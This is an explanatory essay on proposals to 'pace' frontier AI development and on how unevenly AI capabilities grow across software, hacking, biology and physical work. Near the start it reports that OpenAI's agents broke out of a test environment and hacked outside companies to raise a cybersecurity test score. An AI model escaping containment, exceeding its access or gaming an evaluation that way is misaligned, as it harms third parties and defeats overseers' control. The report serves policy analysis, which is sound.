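# Uneven AI progress across domains and the problem of setting a single pace

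## What it means to set one pace for AI

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping that growth. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release more capable models every few months, while legislatures, security teams and employers usually need years to change how they work. Supporters of pacing argue that if the companies get too far ahead, harm will occur before anyone is ready to prevent it, so developers should slow down until laws, defences and labour markets catch up.

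Most proposals use single-rate pacing, which sets one limit on how fast a single measure of AI can grow and applies it to everything AI can do. Governments and companies could agree on such a limit and check compliance fairly easily. But AI improves much faster in some domains than in others. A domain is a field of tasks that share skills and hazards, such as software, cyberattack, biology or office work.

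### Pacing and pausing

The word "pacing" became common after 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time. The signatories wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify a speed, a starting date or a mechanism.

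A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterward paused its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself.

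The list of signatories grew from 1,171 names to the 1,324 that the programmer Simon Willison later counted. Fortune (2026) highlighted the signatures of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Andrew Trask compared early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

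Readers immediately disagreed about what the signatories had asked for. A CNN report published by ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the letter as an appeal to slow AI development. The letter contains no such appeal, and Mowshowitz stressed that the signatories wanted mechanisms for a future slowdown, whether or not anyone ever uses them. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identified three implicit claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development (AI R&D), that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace is a good response to those risks. They took the claims seriously but called "pacing" vague and slowing AI down a drastic step.

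Pacing AI means setting its growth to some positive rate, whereas a pause sets growth to zero for a time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months on training the most powerful systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that this made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Amodei thinks extra time is worth having now because researchers can learn this from today's models, and adds that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) worries about pauses for a different reason: a country that stops may have to resume later from a worse position.

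Whether a pace counts as slow depends on how fast one expects AI to progress otherwise, and much of the dispute over pacing is about that forecast. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball, a signatory of the letter who works at OpenAI, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball and many other signatories expect automated research to speed progress up enormously, so progress could slow from that rate and still be faster than it is today. Most of the letter's opponents don't expect such a speedup, so they read the letter as a request to go slower than now.

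Other critics object to the method, or to the people in charge of it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. He wanted product liability to discipline them, without an approval regime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. From the opposite side, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called "pace" a weasel word and thought the signatories should have asked for the option to stop.

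That last disagreement has since sharpened. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that the United States should pause AI R&D as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Anthropic's first steps, which Parekh (2026) lists in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, fall well short of such a pause: a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may be used to help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the next model.

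### Quantity, rate and scope

Anyone who wants to turn "go slower" into a rule has to choose what to measure, how fast it may grow, and who must follow the rule.

The quantity can be an input to AI development, usually computing power, or a result. One candidate result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Under this plan the limit would rise in steps, whereas under a yearly growth rate it would rise continuously. If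 a regulator announced the steps and their dates in advance, the result would be much the same as setting a rate.

Anyone setting a single pace for AI has to decide whether the rule binds one country or all of them, and whether it covers only the models a company sells or also those it keeps for internal use. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed AI scenarios, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Its plan *AI 2040*, described in Axios' *First look*, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown between the United States and China. About a month later, the group published options for the United States alone.

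### A worked example: 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

In 2023 Cleo Nardo proposed that humanity, meaning every nation, organisation and individual, should keep the growth of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. This remains the clearest early example of a single rate for AI.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training a model takes an immense number of FLOPs, and the total is the usual measure of how much computing the training used. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a quantity that grows by one order of magnitude a year is multiplied by ten each year, and one that grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is multiplied by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

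Nardo set the ceiling for 2022 at 10^24 FLOP and let it rise from there. If C is the total training compute of a model and Y the year, the model complies when

log10(C) < 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022).

The ceiling rises by about 58% a year, since 10^0.2 is about 1.58. It doubles in about 18 months (log10(2) / 0.2 ≈ 1.5 years) and grows exactly tenfold in five years.

| Start of year | log10 of the ceiling | Ceiling in FLOP |
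| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 24.0 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2023 | 24.2 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 24.8 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2029 | 25.4 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2032 | 26.0 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2050 | 29.6 | 4.0 × 10^29 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Nardo used an estimate of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its training, nearly 18 times the ceiling for that year. The logarithm of that figure is 25.45, and a ceiling that rises from 24 by 0.2 a year takes a little over seven years to reach it. If the ceiling rises daily rather than in yearly jumps, it reaches GPT-4's level at the end of March 2029, so the rule would have delayed the model by six years.

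Readers pointed out that because GPT-4 already existed, the target amounted to a moratorium on larger models until 2029. One doubted that companies without a model of that size would accept second-class status for six years. Another worried about unused hardware. Chips improve regardless of the rule, and if permitted training runs grow no faster than chips do, a large stock of idle computing power remains available to anyone willing to cheat. Nardo's rate is slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so the target would slowly shrink that stock.

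Actual growth has been much faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. That is 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, at least three times Nardo's rate. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The ceiling for that month was a hundredth of this and would not have reached Grok 4's level until mid-2035.

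Even a FLOP ceiling that everyone obeyed would have missed some of the progress made since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI R&D to using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. A limit on FLOP would not restrict those efficiency gains. Nardo seems to have foreseen some of this, since the target leaves open how to measure the growth of training runs and describes the FLOP total only as a good proxy.

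### The adaptive limit

Nardo also gave an argument for having a limit at all, in five steps:

1. There is a maximum rate at which an economy can adapt to new technology, the adaptive limit.
2. Going faster than this brings, in general, no social or economic benefit.
3. Going faster brings significant risks and costs.
4. AI is growing faster than the limit.
5. Therefore people should slow it down.

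The first step assumes that economies adjust slowly, because prices are sticky, employees have contracts, and firms take time to reorganise. Nardo guessed that an economy needs five to ten years to absorb something like the first version of ChatGPT, because a university education takes three to six years, people change jobs every five to ten, and large government projects take two to ten. GPT-4 came out a few months after that first version. On this view, society would have lost nothing if OpenAI had waited until some time between 2028 and 2033 to release it, because the reorganisation of work, rather than the quality of the chatbot, is what slows automation.

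Readers criticized the second step, and one of their objections is strong. People don't have to adapt to each model in turn. A company that adopts language models in 2024 starts with the newest one instead of first spending years adjusting to GPT-3.5, just as many developing countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. The effects of GPT-4 therefore unfold over the same years as those of GPT-3.5, and they are larger. A delay would have had downsides, including whatever firms would have spent on fitting their procedures to the weaker model.

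Nardo guessed in reply that GPT-3.5 might move 10% of labour to other work and GPT-4 a further 4%, and said it is better to spread such a shift over five to ten years than over three months. This is a fair defence of the third step, but not of the second. The remaining argument is more modest: fast change has benefits, but shocks do more harm when they arrive together, so some slowing may be worthwhile.

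The five steps also don't explain how to get from "five to ten years to absorb a chatbot" to "58% more training compute a year". Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, suggested the figure of 0.2, which happens to be close to the rate at which training compute grew before the deep-learning boom of the 2010s. A defensible rate would have to start from the adaptation rate, which is the fastest growth in capability that the responsible institutions and defences can absorb. Nobody had measured the adaptation rate in 2023, and Nardo treated it as a single property of the whole economy.

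### Compute shares with a capability gauge

One reader of the 2023 proposal suggested limiting training compute directly but adjusting the limit by a basket of benchmarks, as economists use a basket of goods to track inflation. In August 2026, within days of the open letter, AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a more developed plan with the same structure. It sets out four options for American regulators. The one closest to single-rate pacing controls the pace through how each company's computing power is divided.

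AI companies use their chips mainly to build better models and to run finished ones for customers, which is called inference. Under this option, a frontier company would have to devote at least 70% of its compute to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. This would restrict capability growth while letting the company keep earning money.

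Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the split. They could not easily verify the safety share, because much safety research also makes models better and is hard to tell apart from capability research. AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results and, with a few exceptions, the code from that 25%. A company would then have little reason to do capability research there, since its rivals could use the results without doing the work. The group would start the safety share at around 5% and raise it once the arrangement works. Its modelling assumes that safety work still advances capabilities, by as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would. To close a loophole, companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

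Minimum shares of compute for customers limit only an input to AI progress. To see whether the limits work, the government would also measure the capabilities of frontier models, including unreleased ones, with a unified metric such as the ECI, and adjust the minimum shares based on the results. AI Futures Project does not state how fast the metric may rise, so a regulator would still have to choose the rate. A minimum of 100% for customers would turn pacing into a pause, because no compute would remain for training.

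The group acknowledges that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when the risks are greater and capable AI could help with safety work. In principle, the group prefers direct limits on assessed risk, but it favours compute shares because they are easier to carry out. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a successor plan by two members of the group, keeps the mechanism and simplifies the rule. It would have companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute and would cap the part that goes to capability research at 15%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year.

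### Why negotiators want one number

Nardo took the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement as a model. That target gave governments, companies and campaigners a shared definition of success to measure their plans against, without specifying what any country should do. A number is also easy to explain to non-experts. One reader advised Nardo to speak of 50% a year instead of orders of magnitude, and Leicht's comparison with a motorway speed limit needs no explanation.

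A single pace also makes bargaining easier. Leicht observes that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are "easy to measure and easy to agree to". People with opposite forecasts can accept the same limit. Those who expect a runaway acceleration get protection from it, and those who expect steady progress give up little because they expect progress to stay below the limit anyway. Fist and Khan hope clear thresholds will allow similar compromises, although their thresholds apply to particular risky activities within AI R&D.

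The most practical argument for a compute rule may be that it is easier to enforce. An auditor can add up chip-hours, but judging whether a company's latest system is safe enough takes expertise and discretion, and a government could abuse that discretion to punish a firm it dislikes. AI Futures Project notes that a compute rule applies equally to every frontier company, and that bribery is easier to catch when compliance is clear-cut.

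How far these advantages hold depends on which number is limited. Larsen and Dean admit they cannot give a crisp definition of capability research, so even counting chip-hours takes some judgement. Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. Perplexity depends partly on how a model splits up text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. A developer could also cheat on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They still judge a perplexity limit better than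 nothing. Technical work could fix some of these faults, for instance by measuring perplexity per character.

Even with a better unit, a single number would still have to cover many different domains. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes recent progress as spiky, with AI far ahead in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a computer can check the answer during training. Fist and Khan acknowledge that such gains might not carry over to messier work. Defences also differ by domain. Software companies can use a new model to find and patch their own flaws before attackers get access to the model, but Fist and Khan see no equally easy patch against an engineered virus. A ceiling of 58% a year, or of a set number of index points, is the same for every domain, even though the growth it is meant to restrain and the growth society can absorb both differ from one domain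 to another.

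## How unevenly AI improves, and why

AI is far better at some things than at others, but that alone doesn't show that a single speed limit would fail. "Uneven" can mean three things, each of which gives a regulator a different problem: AI has reached different levels in different domains, it improves at different rates in them, or one new model has suddenly pushed a domain ahead of its past trend.

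### Levels, rates and jumps

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The frontier is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. The researchers gave some of the consultants GPT-4 and compared their work with that of consultants who had no AI. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders scored about 40% higher. The researchers also picked a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, advising a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer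 on this task than those without it.

Jaggedness has since become the general word for a model's uneven abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a way to measure it. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, including perception, memory and reasoning, and would compare a model's score on each with those of a broad sample of adults. A model might rank above nearly everyone in reasoning and below most people in perception. These scores would describe a model's abilities at one moment, so researchers would have to repeat the tests over several years to learn how fast each ability improves.

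Differences in level determine which danger arrives first. If AI improves equally fast at hacking and laboratory biology but starts ahead at hacking, it becomes dangerous at hacking sooner. One limit on the pace could still suit both domains, provided that society can absorb growth equally fast in both and the limit starts early enough for hacking. Differences in rate are harder to accommodate. A limit of one doubling every eight months would restrain a domain that doubles every four months and have no effect on one that doubles every twenty. Jumps reduce warning time. If a company releases a model seven months ahead of trend, defenders lose seven months of preparation at once.

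### Measuring AI in human working time

Most comparisons of growth rates use the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR had noticed that AI agents, meaning models that act step by step with tools, fail more often because they cannot string together a long series of actions than because they lack the skill for any single step. It therefore ranks tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

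To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability p that a model completes a task that takes a person t minutes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here h is the time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, which is about 1.8 on METR's tasks, where β averages about 0.6. With that β, a model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

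Even within software, a model can always succeed at one task and always fail at another that takes people about as long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure is based on how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task.

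In the original trend, which ran from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The seven-month figure held for the whole period, but growth had sped up, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. By May the best models could do nearly everything in the suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

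*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

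These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timings from real people for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but moved doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

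### Nine benchmarks compared

METR's original tasks all involved software or research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks covering science questions, mathematics contests, programming, operating a computer through its screen, and driving. METR used public scores and estimates of how long each task takes a person. Where only an overall percentage was public, it assumed a β of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that percentage. METR called any single result noisy and put more weight on the overall pattern.

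In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled about as fast. If two domains have the same doubling time, the gap between them amounts to a delay. A domain that is 50 times behind needs log2(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings to reach the leading domains' present level, which takes a little under two years at four months per doubling. METR also put the delay at about two years.

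Driving was an exception to this pattern. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about every 20 months, while horizons on practice papers for the AIME, an American mathematics contest, doubled about every three months. At those rates, the horizon grows 16-fold in a year for contest mathematics and 1.5-fold for driving. METR had to use an entirely different method for driving, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is probably too large to come from the method alone.

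In some domains, a time horizon means little. Questions about long videos are not much harder for models than questions about short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 82% correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The price of a freelance programming job also poorly predicted whether a model could do it, and METR does not know why.

METR warned that it had data on few domains where AI has short time horizons, and could not tell whether these domains would catch up or stagnate. It also suspected that people build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to acquire, which would bias any such comparison toward domains where AI improves quickly. The most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks test almost none of the skills these jobs require.

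### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the same idea to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. It requires 80% reliability instead of 50% and limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do with more tokens.

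In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond either trend. AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. AISI's test suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure the model's limit.

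AISI also has two simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end. Mythos Preview completed the first range, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending these networks, and the attacker started with access, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-run company.

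A doubling time of T months corresponds to growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, which puts the measured rates on one scale:

| Domain and period | Reliability | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software, 2019 to 2025 | 50% | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Software, 2023 to 2025 | 50% | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Software, 2024 to 2025 | 50% | 89 days | 17 times |
| Software, November 2026 estimate | 50% | 3.6 months | 10 times |
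| Contest mathematics, July 2025 estimate | 50% | about 3 months | 16 times |
| Hacking, November 2025 estimate | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking, February 2026 estimate | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Driving, July 2025 estimate | different method | about 20 months | 1.5 times |

Small changes in doubling time make large differences over a year. The choice of period matters as much as the domain, since growth in software alone ranges from 3.6 to 17 times per year depending on the period.

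### The Mythos jump

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful public attempt to measure the jump. An attacker needs to find a software flaw and then exploit it by writing an input or program that uses the flaw to do damage. Epoch AI examined these two skills separately.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a domain-specific version of its capabilities index. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored as high as the line predicted for about seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several popular benchmarks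 had become so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a clear gap.

Epoch AI could not establish a comparable jump in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Part of this increase could come from more searching, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their software. Earlier models were also already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had scanned their code with other AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better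 at judging which flaws were serious.

Even "hacking" is therefore too broad a category for a single growth rate. In the same month, the same model was well ahead of trend on one hacking skill and perhaps not on a related one.

### Biology and chemistry

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares models with scientists who have doctorates, using more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. The scientists scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models of 2022 scored about 40% lower than the scientists. Newer models overtook the scientists at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than them, an absolute score of roughly 61%. The same happened in chemistry a little later.

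Models next became able to help with practical laboratory work. In mid-2024 a model first beat experts at diagnosing what had gone wrong in an experiment, and every frontier model that AISI now tests can do so. In late 2024 models first wrote workable protocols (step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures), and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. People without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus if they used AI as well as the internet.

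The models AISI tested were less successful at tasks with many steps that depend on each other. They could retrieve from databases the sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. But they struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

These results do not yield a doubling time. A test score cannot go above 100%, so a model that has scored 60% can never double its score. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem affects every measure of AI capability, because none has a unit that, like a degree on a thermometer, always represents the same amount of change. We therefore cannot tell whether a doubling of the time horizon in hacking is faster progress than a 20-point gain in biology.

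The dates when models reached expert level are easier to compare. Models outperformed biologists with doctorates on written questions in early 2024 and on problem-solving for experiments in mid-2024. They completed their first expert-level hacking tasks, which usually require ten years of experience, in 2025. By that standard, models' knowledge of biology was ahead of their hacking ability, although their hacking may have improved faster since then.

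### Where AI lags

There is little evidence on household robots. In January 2026, METR reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. METR had earlier estimated the same model's horizon on software tasks at about two hours, some 60 times as long. The coffee result is a single measurement of a 2025 model, so it cannot show how fast robots improve.

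Weak visual perception also holds models back. METR partly blames it for the short horizons in computer use, and the paper on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Perception cannot be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on another benchmark that gives them the page's underlying text structure. Although horizons in computer use were short, they grew about as fast as those in programming. AISI also found that models answering questions about photographs of laboratory work went from far below expert level to above it by mid-2025.

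The most important area of slow progress may be work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included some without a checkable answer. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have still improved at evaluation design. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

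Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

AI companies see large differences in AI performance even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on work inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running finished models. Most proposals for pacing would count all of this work as one domain, AI R&D.

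### Why some domains move faster

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A developer gives a model a problem, such as a bug in a program, and the model tries to solve it many times. Another program checks each attempt, for instance by running tests on the repaired code. Training then makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with harder problems. Because no person has to read the attempts, a company can run enormous numbers of them.

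This works only if the check is quick, cheap and hard to fool. Mathematics qualifies when a problem has a known answer or a proof that a computer can verify. Hacking qualifies too, because an attack either works or it doesn't. Many practice exercises hide a short piece of text, called a flag, inside the target system, and a model succeeds if it returns the flag. Choosing a research direction is much harder to check. A good choice may take months to produce results, experts may disagree about it in the meantime, and a model trained against a grader that is easy to fool may learn to get high scores instead of choosing well.

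The recent acceleration fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that setup. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark and could have missed a change.

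Companies also choose where to put their effort. Programming has an immense public archive of code, developers who can judge the results themselves, and paying customers. There is no comparable archive of people's hands doing housework. Some of the effort goes into scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and divides up its work. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over the plain model. Two weeks of concentrated work on a scaffold for hacking raised success by nearly 10 percentage points, and the new version needed only about 13% as many tokens as a basic one to reach the same score. A domain can therefore advance without a new model because engineers worked on it.

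Physical work takes time that faster chips cannot remove. A computer can test a program in seconds, while a cell culture may need days to grow. A robot practising in a real kitchen can learn only as fast as it can move, and its mistakes can break things. Simulations help, but they leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. In biology, these delays affect some tasks far more than others. A model can write a protocol in seconds that would take an expert several hours, but someone still has to carry it out to learn whether it works. It makes sense that models advanced first in biological knowledge and advice, which developers can test with written questions.

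The ease of checking also distorts measurements of AI progress. METR points out that anything a computer can grade automatically can be used as a training exercise, and companies train their models heavily on such exercises. AI therefore improves fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark. METR has seen performance drop substantially when people judge a model's work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

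### Whether the rates really differ

One interpretation of this evidence is that AI's abilities vary enormously across domains but its rates of improvement do not. METR's comparison of nine benchmarks supports this. Computer use lagged programming by about two years but improved at a similar pace, and METR found no domain in which progress had clearly slowed below an exponential trend. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking is also close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software data for the same period and the same 80% reliability. A plausible explanation is that a better base model helps in every domain at once. If this interpretation is right, setting a single pace would be less of a problem, because a regulator could slow all hazardous domains in proportion, although they would still reach their danger points at different times.

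AI's rates of improvement are most similar in domains that resemble each other. Hacking is largely a kind of programming, and automatic checks work well in both, so their similar growth is weak evidence about nursing or robotics. Driving, the one physical domain in METR's comparison, improved several times more slowly than the rest. Progress in software and hacking then diverged, at least for a time, with Mythos Preview. When AISI added the model to METR's software data, the doubling time barely changed, from 4.2 months to 4.0, but in hacking the model performed far above the existing trend.

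Domains with equal doubling times may also be progressing unequally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nobody has tested this outside software, but if computer use behaves similarly, its rapid doublings in 2025 came from a range where each doubling adds little difficulty, and its progress could slow as its horizon lengthens.

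The newest evidence against equal rates comes from ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' tasks with those predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measured horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026.

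The difference in levels is too large to dismiss. The difference in growth is less certain, because it was measured over only four months and employees may give better models harder work, which would hold the measured horizon down. Naam's critics add that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be further ahead. If the slower growth continues, the widest difference in rates will be within software, between problems a computer can grade and the rest of a programmer's job, rather than between software and another domain.

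## Whether one number can stand for AI capability

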